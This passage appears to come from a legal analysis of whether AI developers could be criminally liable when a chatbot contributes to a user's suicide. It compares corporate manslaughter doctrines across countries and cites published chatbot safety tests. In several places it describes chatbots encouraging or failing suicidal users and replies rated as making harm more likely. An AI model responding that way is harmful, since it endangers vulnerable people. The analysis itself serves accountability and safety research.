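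Roper therefore doubts that the senior-management test is the main obstacle. That may be right for small firms, but the cases so far provide little evidence about large ones. Twenty of the 29 convicted companies pleaded guilty, and most were so small that nobody could seriously dispute who ran them, so judges have rarely had to interpret the test. Of the 13 organisations that prosecutors charged but failed to convict, five were large or very large. Large defendants can also pay for a much better defence. The Maidstone trust spent nearly £500,000 on its defence, and a leading AI developer could easily spend more.

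If Roper's explanation is right and prosecutors often settle for a health and safety conviction, they may be less willing to settle where health and safety law barely applies, as with a foreign developer that has no operations in Britain. Prosecutors might then have to choose between a manslaughter trial and no case at all, and they could well choose no case.

Healthcare is a useful comparison because deaths there, like deaths linked to chatbots, often follow the failure of several safeguards. In *Patient Safety and Organisational Accountability* (2026), Bennett and Alghrani point out that no NHS trust has ever been convicted of corporate manslaughter. They attribute this to the difficulty of proving a gross breach, tracing causation through a complicated system and connecting the failure to senior management.

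Bennett and Alghrani use the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and a patient comes to harm when the holes line up. A chatbot's refusals, crisis referrals and human reviews could fail in the same way. The 2007 Act lets a prosecutor combine these failures, but a jury may still hesitate to find a gross breach if each one looks small. Bennett and Alghrani want Parliament to clarify the senior-management requirement and courts to make more use of orders that force an organisation to fix the problem or publicise its conviction.

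The developer in the example chose its own launch date and could have waited six weeks, which would help a prosecutor. An NHS hospital trust, by contrast, can often blame a shortage of money or staff that it did not create, and it cannot stop treating patients until conditions improve.

### Attributing a senior manager's crime to the company

Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes a company guilty of offences that its senior managers commit within the scope of their authority. It was partly a response to the weaknesses of the identification doctrine. The government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025), says the doctrine put small companies at a disadvantage because prosecutors could easily identify the one or two directors who oversaw everything.

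The 2026 Act uses the 2007 Act's definition of a senior manager, but it does not let the prosecutor fill gaps in the case against one manager with other people's knowledge or mistakes. That manager need not sit on the board. The law firm McDermott notes that, according to the Act's official notes, job title, pay and even employment status do not determine who is a senior manager, and that whether an activity is a "substantial part" of the business depends on its importance. A head of safety with a small team could therefore qualify. The manager also need not have been authorised to commit a crime. According to Anthony Collins, another law firm, it is enough that the manager was authorised to do that type of act, or that someone in that position would ordinarily do it. The firm suggests that the rule could cover a head of health and safety who commits gross negligence manslaughter through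 systematic non-compliance.

In the example, the head of product is the only likely candidate. The head of safety understood the danger better but had tried to prevent the launch. Deciding how long to test a model was clearly part of the head of product's job, but the prosecutor would have to prove personal gross negligence in the face of a serious and obvious risk of death. The head of product knew that the tests were incomplete and that the head of safety had objected, but had not seen the tester's report. A jury might convict on that evidence, though it would have more doubt than under the 2007 Act.

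If the manager is guilty, the company has little to argue except the unresolved question of whether section 250 covers manslaughter. Slaughter and May (2026), in *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*, emphasise that good compliance procedures are no defence and that the crime need not have benefited the company. McNeill objects in *Getting corporates in the dock* (2025) that the rule puts deterrence ahead of strict legal fairness. This objection is persuasive where a manager defies company policy for private reasons, but much weaker where a manager shortens safety tests to help the company beat a competitor.

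The senior manager rule may not save prosecutors much work. Red Lion Chambers expect that prosecutors will need to examine about as much evidence to identify a senior manager as they did to identify a directing mind. As of July 2026, no appeal court had interpreted "senior manager" or "scope of authority" in this context.

### Respondeat superior and collective knowledge in the United States

American federal courts use a rule called respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". A company is guilty if an employee or other agent commits a crime within the scope of their work and at least partly to benefit the company. The employee can be very junior, and the company can be guilty even if it had forbidden the conduct. Slaughter and May say the intended benefit is an important part of the American justification for punishing the company.

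The head of product plainly meant to benefit the developer by launching early. But someone at the company must still have committed the offence, and in the example the tester who knew about the defect had no say over the launch, while the chief executive approved the launch without knowing about the defect. If criminal negligence is enough, as in California, the prosecutor could argue that a reasonable person in the head of product's position would have taken the written objection seriously. To prove recklessness, the prosecutor would have to show that the head of product was aware of a serious danger to users, which is more than knowing that a test was unfinished.

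Some states have narrower rules. Under the Model Penal Code, a company is guilty of most serious crimes only if its board or a "high managerial agent" authorised, committed or recklessly tolerated them. The head of product would probably qualify as a high managerial agent, but the tester would not.

When no single employee had all the knowledge an offence requires, prosecutors sometimes argue that the company knew everything its employees knew between them. This theory of collective knowledge comes mainly from *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). The bank had failed to report 31 cash withdrawals by one customer, although the law required it to report any above $10,000. Each time, the customer had presented several cheques that were individually for less than $10,000 but together came to more. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of its employees' knowledge,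 and the appeal court approved the instruction.

In the example, the tester knew that crisis referrals failed in long conversations, and the analyst knew that thousands of distressed users had such conversations. The theory combines their knowledge, so the company "knew" that it was about to release a product that would fail people in danger.

Recklessness is hard to prove by combining what different people knew, because it requires consciously ignoring a risk. If each person knew only one of the facts that together reveal the risk, no one consciously ignored it. The jury in the bank's case also had evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its reporting duties, so some scholars read the case as one about deliberate ignorance.

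In *Commonwealth v. Life Care Centers of America* (2010), a case much closer to a chatbot death, the highest court in Massachusetts rejected the theory. A nursing home resident had died after leaving the building in her wheelchair and falling down steps, and prosecutors wanted to convict the company of involuntary manslaughter by combining several employees' mistakes. The court held that at least one employee must have had the required state of mind. The decision does not bind courts in Florida or California, but a developer would certainly cite it.

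Collective knowledge should be less controversial if the offence requires only criminal negligence. The prosecutor would then argue that a reasonable company would have connected the tester's report with the analyst's figures, so it would not matter that nobody did.

### Canada's combined conduct and Australia's corporate culture

Canada has dealt with the problem by statute. Under section 22.1 of its Criminal Code, the court can combine the conduct of several representatives and consider whether one person who had done all of it would be guilty. The prosecutor must also prove a marked failing by the senior officer responsible for the relevant part of the business, or by the senior officers together.

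In the example, the court would imagine one employee who discovered the defect, knew how many users it endangered, cut the testing and released the model anyway. That person would be at serious risk of conviction. The prosecutor would then turn to the senior officers, who had set up no reliable system for passing on test results and had gone ahead despite a written objection. This approach probably fits the rushed launch better than any American rule.

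The senior officer need not hold a high position in the company. In 2009 four workers died in Toronto when a suspended platform collapsed, and their employer, Metron Construction, pleaded guilty to criminal negligence causing death. The senior officer whose failings made the company guilty was a site supervisor.

Australia's federal Criminal Code goes further by letting a prosecutor prove a company's state of mind through its "corporate culture", meaning the attitudes, policies and practices of the company or the relevant part of it. A company can be at fault if its culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, or if it failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. To prove negligence, a prosecutor can combine the conduct of several employees and rely on inadequate supervision or poor systems for getting information to the people who need it, as when the tester's report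 went unread.

Staff messages showing that the developer always put launch dates ahead of finishing tests could be evidence of such a culture. However, the federal code mainly governs federal offences, and most homicide law in Australia belongs to the states and territories. Prosecutors have also rarely relied on the code's culture provisions. For deaths linked to chatbots, these provisions are more useful as a model for reform than as a basis for a charge.

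### Whether a chatbot's words are the company's act

Each of these rules attributes the conduct of people to a company, but a chatbot is neither a person nor an employee. Krook (2026) explains in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an AI system has no legal personality, no legal capacity to act and no guilty mind. It cannot commit the crime that respondeat superior would attribute to its developer, and a Canadian court could not treat it as one of the company's representatives.

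A chatbot's words might be criminal if a person wrote them. Krook notes that in English law even brief encouragement can make someone an accomplice to a killing. If an employee had typed what some plaintiffs allege a chatbot wrote, the prosecutor would have an obvious suspect and perhaps a way to prosecute the company.

Fault can be easier to prove in a civil case. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible when the chatbot on its website gave a bereaved customer wrong information about fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The customer had to show only that the airline had been careless about the accuracy of its website, not that it had a guilty mind.

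For negligence offences, a prosecutor can largely avoid the problem by basing the charge on human decisions. The company's criminal conduct would be releasing and running the model without reasonable care, and the chatbot's replies would be how that conduct caused harm. The prosecutor would not have to treat the chatbot as an employee, just as nobody had to treat the Herald's bow doors as an employee of P&O. The official notes to the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007* support this approach, since they make liability depend on gross negligence in how an organisation runs its activities.

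The prosecutor would only need to prove carelessness about a type of failure, such as crisis referrals disappearing in long conversations, even though the developer could usually show that nobody could have predicted the particular message a user received. Krook warns that the common law is reluctant to punish omissions, so the developer might also argue that it merely failed to intervene. In the rushed launch, however, managers released the model and kept it running, which are both acts.

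Human decisions are less helpful if the offence requires knowledge or intention that no employee had. Suppose monitoring software flagged a user's messages as suicidal on 200 occasions, but no employee saw the alerts. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), the American law professor Mihailis Diamantis draws on the philosophical idea that a notebook can be part of someone's mind if they rely on it as other people rely on memory. Diamantis suggests that, by analogy, software that a company uses to gather information and make decisions could be part of the company's mind. The company would then have known that the user was in danger.

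The argument is more convincing for monitoring software than for the chatbot's replies, because monitoring software does work that the developer's staff would otherwise do, while the chatbot answers customers. Even so, the argument could discourage monitoring, since a developer that scanned every conversation would "know" about far more danger than one that scanned none. A court could reduce that risk by also holding companies responsible for failing to monitor conversations. No court appears to have convicted a company of homicide on this theory.

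Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, proposes that courts infer a company's intentions from the systems it adopts and keeps. Bant calls this "systems intentionality". If a company designs and keeps using a procedure that predictably produces a certain result, a court may conclude that the company intends that result, whatever individual managers were thinking.

*Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), a civil case, shows what such evidence might look like. The High Court of Australia upheld a finding that a college had acted unconscionably by removing two enrolment checks that protected unsuitable students from signing up for expensive online courses, despite knowing the risk. A developer that removed a crisis safeguard because it interrupted conversations would be in a similar position, at least if it knew the likely consequences.

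Bant's approach is promising where a developer keeps a system running after learning that it is dangerous. It is less persuasive for the rushed launch, because the company built crisis referrals and employed people to test them. The company's systems suggest careless safety work more than an intention to harm anyone, which is another reason to charge an offence of negligence.

### Why prosecutors did not charge Uber

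Prosecutors have already had to decide whether to charge a company over a death involving its autonomous technology. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A year later, a county prosecutor said there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Prosecutors did charge the backup driver, who had been streaming video on a phone and eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment.

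Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* cites the decision and Ford's acquittal over the Pinto as evidence that technology makers are hard to convict unless they disregarded a known and specific danger. This is reasonable, but the prosecutor gave almost no explanation, and one office's decision not to charge does not bind anyone else.

The decision also came before the National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in November 2019. The Board blamed the driver's inattention but also criticised Uber's inadequate safety culture. The software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Under the 2007 Act, a prosecutor could have presented all of this to a jury as one failure of management, but the usual American rules would still have required proof that an employee had the necessary state of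 mind.

In Tempe, the car also had a backup driver whose job was to prevent a crash. Nobody is normally watching in that way when a user talks to a chatbot, and in a suicide the only person in the conversation is the one who died. A developer therefore could not easily blame someone in the backup driver's position, although it might blame a reviewer who missed an alert. It could more plausibly argue that the user or their family could have acted differently, but that argument concerns causation more than the company's fault.

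### When executives can be charged personally

A company's guilt does not by itself make an executive guilty. In England, the charge against an executive would be gross negligence manslaughter. The Crown Prosecution Service considers this charge more likely to be appropriate in a small company, where one person may be responsible for most of the failure. In a large developer, work is divided among many people, which makes the 2007 Act useful against the company but also protects its executives.

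Courts have imprisoned managers for these offences. After two workers drowned in a tanker at the animal feed company Greenfeeds, a senior manager received 13 years for gross negligence manslaughter and a director received 20 months, according to Kingsley Napley.

A health and safety charge requires less. Under section 37 of the 1974 Act, a director or manager is guilty of the company's offence if it happened with their consent or connivance, or because of their neglect. A director of FDS Waste Services received a six-month suspended sentence on this basis after a reversing vehicle killed an employee. But prosecutors must first prove that the company committed a health and safety offence.

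In the United States, executives can be guilty of homicide if they took part in the conduct and had the required state of mind. Federal law sometimes requires less. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket president over rats in a food warehouse because he had the authority to prevent the violation and had not done so. But this rule covers regulatory offences such as selling contaminated food, not manslaughter. Canada also convicts individuals separately from their companies. A project manager at Metron received three and a half years in prison for criminal negligence over the Toronto deaths.

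In the example, the head of product is most at risk of personal liability and the head of safety is least at risk. The chief executive could say that the summary was misleading, but that defence would be weaker if they had asked for short summaries with no bad news. An executive in San Francisco could also face extradition to England.

Executives and their employer may have opposite interests. An accused head of product would want to show that the board knew about the shortened tests and approved them, which is what a prosecutor would want to prove against the company. The lawyers at the Red Lion Chambers seminar expected section 250 to create more conflicts of this kind.

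### The records that would prove or disprove fault

Most of the evidence would come from the developer's files. The Crown Prosecution Service mentions earlier near misses, breaches of the company's written procedures and signs of cost cutting as relevant to whether a breach was gross. Krook adds internal tests, audits and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Such records could help either the prosecution or the defence.

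| Record | What would suggest fault | What would help the company |
|---|---|---|
| Test plan and actual schedule | Managers dropped relevant tests to meet a launch date | The dropped tests duplicated earlier ones |
| Test and red-team results | The model failed distressed users before release | It performed well in long, realistic conversations |
| Launch approval papers | Decision-makers saw a warning, or a summary left it out | They discussed the risk and added safeguards |
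| Written safety policy | Staff bypassed the company's own rules | Staff followed a policy that outside experts considered sound |
| Messages about competitors and costs | Managers treated safety tests as an obstacle | Managers had delayed earlier launches for safety reasons |
| Complaints and incident reports | Similar failures had already endangered users | Staff investigated quickly and corrected the problem |
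| Monitoring logs | Alerts about users in danger went unread | Reviewers saw alerts promptly and acted on them |
| Organisation charts and job descriptions | Senior managers controlled testing and release | A junior employee acted against clear instructions |

If the tester had never written the report, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that anyone at the company knew about the defect, and a charge based on recklessness could fail. Under the 2007 Act or section 22.1 in Canada, however, the missing report might count against the developer, because a company that releases a product to millions of people should have a way of recording what its testers find.

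## Proving a duty and its gross breach

A prosecutor with a developer's test results and monitoring logs still has to show that the developer's failings were bad enough to be criminal and, in many cases, that it owed the dead user a duty of care. In most American states, prosecutors do not have to prove a separate duty if the homicide charge is based on an act, such as releasing a dangerous model, but they do if it is based on an omission, such as failing to stop a conversation. English prosecutors have to prove a duty in both situations.

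### The duty that comes with supplying a chatbot

In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held that a drinks manufacturer owed a duty of care to a woman who said she had become ill after finding a snail in her ginger beer. English courts have since accepted that manufacturers must take reasonable care not to injure the people who use their products. But a chatbot can harm someone only through words, and usually only through what the user then does, so a court would probably treat a developer's duty as new.

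For new situations, the Crown Prosecution Service's *Gross Negligence Manslaughter* relies on three conditions from *Caparo v Dickman* (1990). The harm must have been foreseeable, the defendant and the victim must have had a close enough relationship (proximity), and it must be fair and just to impose liability. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court added that judges should mainly reason by analogy with existing duties.

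Proximity should be fairly easy to prove. A developer deals with each user directly, usually keeps a record of what they wrote, and can change or withdraw the service at any time. The ginger beer manufacturer in *Donoghue v Stevenson* could do none of this once the bottle had left the factory.

Fairness is more open to dispute. The developer could compare itself to a novelist, who ordinarily owes no duty to a reader who reacts badly to a book, but a chatbot, unlike a novel, replies to an individual user who says they want to die. An English court would probably accept that a developer must take reasonable care in designing, testing and running a chatbot, but would be more reluctant to make it responsible for protecting every user from self-harm.

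American civil courts may rule on the question before any criminal court does. *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (Gibson, 2026) reports that three complaints against OpenAI in October 2026 allege negligence, product liability and invasion of privacy. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge let a negligence claim proceed before the parties settled.

### Rescue, monitoring and emotional reliance

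A failure to act cannot be gross negligence manslaughter unless the defendant already had a duty to act, according to the Crown Prosecution Service. For example, someone in England who watches a stranger drown generally commits no offence, even if they could easily have thrown a rope. A developer could argue that it did not create a suicidal user's crisis and had no duty to end it. Law360 reported that OpenAI denied having a duty to warn in the Florida State University civil suit, which is a similar argument, though that case does not concern a suicide.

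The main exception comes from *R v Evans* (2009). Gemma Evans supplied heroin to her 16-year-old half-sister, who injected it herself and showed signs of an overdose. Evans stayed with her but did not call for help, and the girl died. The Court of Appeal upheld Evans's conviction. It held that if someone helps create a situation and knows, or ought to know, that it has become life-threatening, they will normally have a duty to take reasonable steps to save the other person.

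Suppose a chatbot spent weeks agreeing with a user that nobody else understood them, and the user then wrote that they planned to die that night. A prosecutor could argue that the developer had helped create the danger and, if its software flagged the message, ought to have known about it. Reasonable steps might include a crisis referral and an urgent human review. If the user was already suicidal and the chatbot did not increase the danger, the prosecutor would have to rely on the duty that came with supplying the service rather than on *Evans*.

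Monitoring could also create a duty, because a person who takes charge of someone's safety must do it with reasonable care. In *Barrett v Ministry of Defence* (1995), a naval airman drank himself unconscious at a base in Norway. His colleagues put him to bed without watching him properly, and he choked to death. The Court of Appeal held that the navy had no duty to stop him drinking, but that the Ministry was liable for what happened after his colleagues took charge of him.

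The comparison is strongest when a developer has promised a particular kind of help. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a safeguard that lets adult users name someone the company may alert if it has serious concerns about the user. If a user names a sister and she agrees, both might reasonably rely on that alert. Scanning conversations in the background is a weaker basis for a duty, because users may not know about it or change their behaviour in response.

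A duty that arose only if a developer monitored its chatbot would discourage monitoring. It would be better to base the duty on supplying the chatbot and ask whether a reasonable developer would have monitored it.

A third argument, made in Krook's *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), is that people become easier to manipulate as they grow more emotionally dependent, and that this is a foreseeable risk of giving chatbots human personalities. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15 per cent of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests.

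Still, affection does not ordinarily create a legal duty between adults, and an adult who confides in a friend usually cannot sue that friend for bad advice. The argument from reliance is more persuasive against a company that markets a companion to lonely teenagers. Even then, reliance is probably more useful for showing how much care the company should have taken than for proving that it owed a duty.

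### How bad the breach must be in England

The leading case on gross negligence is *Regina v Adomako*, decided by the House of Lords in 1994. John Adomako was an anaesthetist who failed for several minutes to notice that a patient's breathing tube had become disconnected during an eye operation. Lord Mackay said the jury had to decide whether, given the risk of death, the defendant's conduct was "so bad in all the circumstances" that it amounted to a crime. He admitted that this test was partly circular, because jurors must convict if they think the conduct was criminal, but he thought any attempt to define the threshold more closely would produce only "spurious precision".

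Later judges have tried to stop juries convicting too easily. In *R v Misra* (2004), the Court of Appeal approved a jury direction that even very serious mistakes are "nowhere near enough". In *R v Sellu* (2016), it quashed a surgeon's conviction partly because the trial judge had not explained clearly enough how a very serious lapse differs from truly exceptionally bad conduct.

*R v Rose* is the most important of these cases for a developer that skipped a safety test. The Court of Appeal's *Honey Maria Rose v R* (2017) sets out the facts. Rose, an optometrist, gave a seven-year-old boy a routine eye examination and recorded no concerns. Photographs taken that day showed a swollen optic nerve, for which any competent optometrist would have referred him urgently. He died five months later from a build-up of fluid in the brain that surgeons could have treated.

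A jury convicted Rose, but the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. The prosecution had to prove that a reasonable person with the knowledge available at the time would have foreseen a serious and obvious risk of death. It could not rely on what Rose would have learned by doing her job properly. An obvious risk had to be clear already, and the chance that a test would reveal something life-threatening was not enough. Albion Chambers' *When morality and the law divides* notes that the Court of Appeal used similar definitions in *R v Broughton* (2020).

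Mullock (2018), in *Gross Negligence (Medical) Manslaughter and the Puzzling Implications of Negligent Ignorance*, calls this a subtle change to the *Adomako* test, because the risk must actually have been obvious, not merely one that ought to have been. The court reasoned that professionals would otherwise risk a manslaughter conviction whenever they missed a routine check that would have revealed a fatal condition. That concern is sensible when an optometrist sees a healthy-looking child, but the rule is less reassuring when a company has a commercial reason not to run a test that would reveal the risk.

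The rule would seriously weaken a case against the head of product in the rushed launch. The written objection showed only that tests might reveal a danger. The case would be much stronger against a manager who had also read the tester's report. The Crown Prosecution Service emphasises that *Rose* does not protect people who fail to act despite clear and convincing warnings.

A prosecutor has more scope to argue corporate manslaughter, because a jury could decide that a reasonable company would have finished the tests. Under section 8 of the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, jurors must consider whether the company broke any relevant health and safety legislation and, if so, how serious the failure was and how much risk of death it posed. They may also consider official safety guidance and whether attitudes or accepted practices within the company encouraged such a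 failure.

This list suits factories better than chatbots because British health and safety law has very little on chatbots. Even the reference to company culture covers only attitudes that led to a breach of safety legislation. But section 8 also allows the jury to consider anything else it thinks relevant, and evidence about competitors, internal policies and pressure to launch would mostly be considered under that provision. A company with reasonable safeguards is not guilty merely because someone died despite them.

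### Gross deviation in American law

The Model Penal Code's definitions of recklessness and negligence both require a "gross deviation." The defendant must have taken a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and taking it must have departed grossly from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved in the same situation.

Because the risk must be unjustifiable, the jury has to consider why the defendant took it. A surgeon may reasonably attempt an operation that kills one patient in five if the patient would otherwise die. A developer could similarly point to its chatbot's benefits, but only those that depended on taking the risk would count. In the rushed launch, users could have had the same benefits six weeks later, after the tests, so the chatbot's general usefulness would not justify the hurry. The company would have to show that the delay would have deprived users of something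 important.

### Why the jury acquitted Ford

On 10 August 1978, a van hit a 1973 Ford Pinto from behind in Elkhart County, Indiana. The Pinto caught fire, killing three young women. The local prosecutor, Michael Cosentino, charged Ford with reckless homicide, claiming the company had known the fuel tank was vulnerable and had saved money instead of fixing it. The maximum fine was $30,000. After a ten-week trial, the jury found Ford not guilty.

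The jurors saw much less of the evidence about Ford's knowledge than the public had. Epstein writes in *Is Pinto a Criminal?* (1980) that the judge excluded Ford's tests on earlier Pintos because their design differed from the 1973 model's. He also excluded several documents that Cosentino considered crucial, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Judge in Pinto crash case admits making key errors*. *The Case of the Exploding Pinto* (2017) reports that the judge limited the issue of recklessness to whether Ford had been too slow with a recall during a 41-day period. Ford had announced that recall before the crash, so it could say it was already dealing with the problem.

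Some jurors said afterwards that they did not think the Pinto was safe but that Cosentino had not presented enough evidence, according to Becker, Jipson and Bruce in *The Pinto Legacy*. The foreman said a few of them felt "a little shortchanged" by what the judge had let them see. Prosecutors put the difference in speed between the vehicles at 15 to 35 miles per hour, but Ford put it above 55, where a safer tank might have made no difference.

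The jury never had to decide whether everything Ford knew about the Pinto made its decisions reckless, so the acquittal is weaker evidence than Just Security suggests that manufacturers are hard to convict. A prosecutor with a developer's full test history could be in a much stronger position.

Epstein, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, thought Ford should never have been prosecuted. Civil courts expect manufacturers to balance the cost of a precaution against the injuries it would prevent. A company that does so knows that some people will die in accidents it could have prevented at greater cost. Epstein argued that this should not count as recklessness in criminal law, even if the company makes an honest mistake in the calculation. Prosecutors said Ford had refused to spend $200 million fitting a $10 part to 20 million vehicles, which would have prevented an estimated 180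 deaths and about as many injuries. Ignoring the injuries, that comes to about $1.1 million for each death prevented.

Epstein is right that a company is not reckless just because it knows its product will be involved in some deaths. His defence of honest mistakes is less convincing if the offence is gross negligence, because an honest belief can still be grossly unreasonable. His defence also depends on the company having made a calculation, and in the rushed launch nobody compared the cost of waiting six weeks with the danger to users.

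### What Marjorie Knoller knew about her dogs

In January 2001, two very large dogs belonging to Marjorie Knoller and Robert Noel killed their neighbour Diane Whipple in the hallway of their San Francisco apartment building. The Supreme Court of California's *The People v. Marjorie Knoller* describes many warnings. The dogs' previous keeper had told Knoller that they had killed sheep. A vet had written to her that they were untrained and would be a liability in any household, and mentioned a boy who had lost an arm in an attack by large dogs. The dogs had been out of control or had threatened people or other animals about 30 times. Knoller had admitted in a letter that she was not strong enough to handle the larger one.

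The jury convicted Knoller of second-degree murder and both owners of involuntary manslaughter. The murder conviction depended on "implied malice", a California rule under which a person can be guilty of murder without wanting anyone to die. The trial judge thought the rule required Knoller to have known that death was highly probable, and granted her a new trial. An appeal court thought it was enough that she knew the dogs might seriously injure someone. The California Supreme Court rejected both views in 2007. It held that Knoller had to know that her conduct endangered someone's life, but did not have to think that death was likely. A lower-court judge reinstated the murder conviction in 2008.

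Knoller had been warned about the two dogs that killed Whipple, and the jury heard nearly all of those warnings. The Ford jurors heard much less about what the company knew. For a developer, the closest equivalent to the vet's letter would be a report that the current version of its chatbot had encouraged suicidal users, sent to someone who could withdraw that version. A general article about the dangers of AI would be much weaker evidence.

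The trial judge in *Knoller* was sure that the owners knew the dogs would hurt someone, but was not convinced that Knoller knew they would kill. A developer could make a similar distinction. Evidence that managers knew a chatbot made some users lonely or dependent would not prove that they knew it endangered lives. But Noel's conviction for involuntary manslaughter should still concern executives. He was not in the hallway when the dogs attacked, but he had helped keep them in the building despite the warnings.

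### Whether the developer could foresee the death

A developer might foresee that some of its users will die by suicide, that a particular group is at special risk, or that one identifiable user is in danger. Evidence that it foresaw danger to one identifiable user is usually the most useful to a prosecutor.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so this was about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts the number of weekly users above 900 million. At the same rate, that would be about 1.35 million people.

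These numbers show that OpenAI could have expected suicidal people to use its product, and they are a good reason to expect careful testing and crisis referrals. But they do not show how many people ChatGPT harmed, because they count people in distress, including those it may have helped. The World Health Organization estimates that about nine in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 81,000 of 900 million users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone.

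When a chatbot has many users, some of its replies will almost certainly be bad. In *R v Rudling* (2016), the Court of Appeal said that a serious risk of death is not the same as a remote possibility that nobody can eliminate. A prosecutor therefore has to show that the chatbot added to the danger in a way the company could have recognised and reduced.

Evidence about a vulnerable group of users can help show that the developer could have foreseen the danger. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 630,000 of 900 million. Such users may be more likely to believe a chatbot that agrees with their delusions. Minors are another vulnerable group, especially if the developer knows from their accounts or conversations that they are young. Group evidence is strongest when combined with evidence of a known fault. In *Helping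 people when they need it most*, published in August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could fail in long conversations and that its software sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. After that, the company could not plausibly claim to be surprised by such failures. If the death happened earlier, a prosecutor would need older internal documents to show that the company already knew of these faults.

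*R v Kuddus* (2019) shows why it matters who knew that an individual was in danger. A 15-year-old girl mentioned her nut allergy in an online order to a takeaway restaurant and died after eating the meal. A jury convicted the owner of gross negligence manslaughter. Crimeline's *Mohammed Kuddas* (2019) reports that he argued the judge's directions had treated the customer's message to the business as enough, whatever he personally knew. The Court of Appeal allowed his appeal.

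If monitoring software flagged a suicidal user but no manager saw the alert, *Kuddus* would be a strong defence for any manager charged with gross negligence manslaughter. It would be less useful to a company charged under the 2007 Act, because the prosecutor could argue that the failure to deliver the alert to anyone was the gross breach. If a reviewer read the alert and closed the case without following the company's rules, the company could no longer say that nobody knew this user was in danger, but the prosecutor would still have to connect the mistake to senior management.

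### How chatbots have answered people at risk

OpenAI published its October 2025 estimates alongside tests of an updated GPT-5. In more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, 91 per cent of the new model's replies met the company's standards under automated grading, compared with 77 per cent for the version released that August. In another set of conversations, about severe mental health symptoms such as psychosis, the figure rose from 27 to 92 per cent. Clinicians who reviewed 630 replies about suicide and self-harm found 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o.

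OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to make the models fail, so the 27 per cent score does not mean that ChatGPT mishandled three-quarters of real conversations. It is also unclear when the company first had the result. If it devised the test after releasing the model, under *Rose* a prosecutor could not use the score to show what managers knew at launch. The score would still be relevant to whether they should have kept that version running after seeing the result.

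*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), an independent study by Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, covered a broader range of harms. The researchers collected 18 reported cases involving addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis or suicide. They varied the user's age, gender, income and circumstances to create 2,160 scenarios, and ran each with four models, including GPT-5. The simulated users' messages became more alarming in stages. Another AI model judged each reply, and rated 37 per cent as making harm more likely and 53 per cent as making it less likely. The chatbots tended to do worse with elderly users.

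The 37 per cent figure is not the rate of dangerous replies to suicidal people, because suicide was only one of the six subjects, the users were simulated, and the AI judge was given each reply without the earlier conversation. Judging replies in isolation is a particular weakness, since a reply that looks kind on its own may be harmful after weeks of similar ones. The study is more useful as evidence that realistic testing was possible by 2025, which would make it harder for a developer that had never tried anything similar to claim that nobody knew how to do it.

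Ryan McBain and colleagues at the RAND Corporation ran a narrower test in 2025. They asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions related to suicide, 100 times each, and compared the answers with clinicians' ratings of how risky it would be to answer directly. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions clinicians rated riskiest, but they did not reliably distinguish between questions with intermediate levels of risk. If a case depended on an answer to one of those intermediate questions, the developer could fairly argue that even a careful company had not solved the problem.

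Each of these results applies to a particular version of a model. A test of GPT-5 is weak evidence about a death involving a 2026 model, and a company cannot excuse an older model by pointing to a newer one's good score. The prosecutor would need results for the version the dead user was talking to, preferably with the same safeguards switched on.

### What a reasonable developer would have done

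English courts judge professionals against competent people in the same role. Under *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept the treatment, even if other doctors disagree. Courts can still reject an accepted practice if it is illogical. A developer would want to use the same test, but AI safety lacks the medical profession's compulsory training and long-established standards. A court would have to decide whose opinion was responsible, and many of the leading experts work for the defendant or its competitors.

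The most obvious test would be to compare the defendant's safeguards with its competitors'. If every other large developer referred suicidal users to a crisis line and the defendant did not, the prosecutor would have a simple case. The comparison can also help the defence. At Ford's trial, its lawyers showed that well over 90 per cent of American cars had their fuel tanks in the same position as the Pinto's. Epstein points out that civil courts do not treat common practice as a complete defence, because an entire industry can be careless. Prosecutors would still struggle to persuade a jury that a company departed grossly from reasonable standards by doing what everyone else did.

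The company's own policies can show what it thought was necessary and practical. If its rules required reviewers to read urgent alerts within an hour, but managers provided so few reviewers that reading them took up to a week, the jury could infer that the managers knew the staffing was inadequate. But a policy should not automatically set the legal standard. Otherwise a developer that promised a one-hour review and took two hours would look worse than one that promised nothing, and company lawyers would advise against ambitious safety policies.

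Legislation provides a more independent standard. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, but exempts products such as customer service bots. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot might dispute whether it applies.

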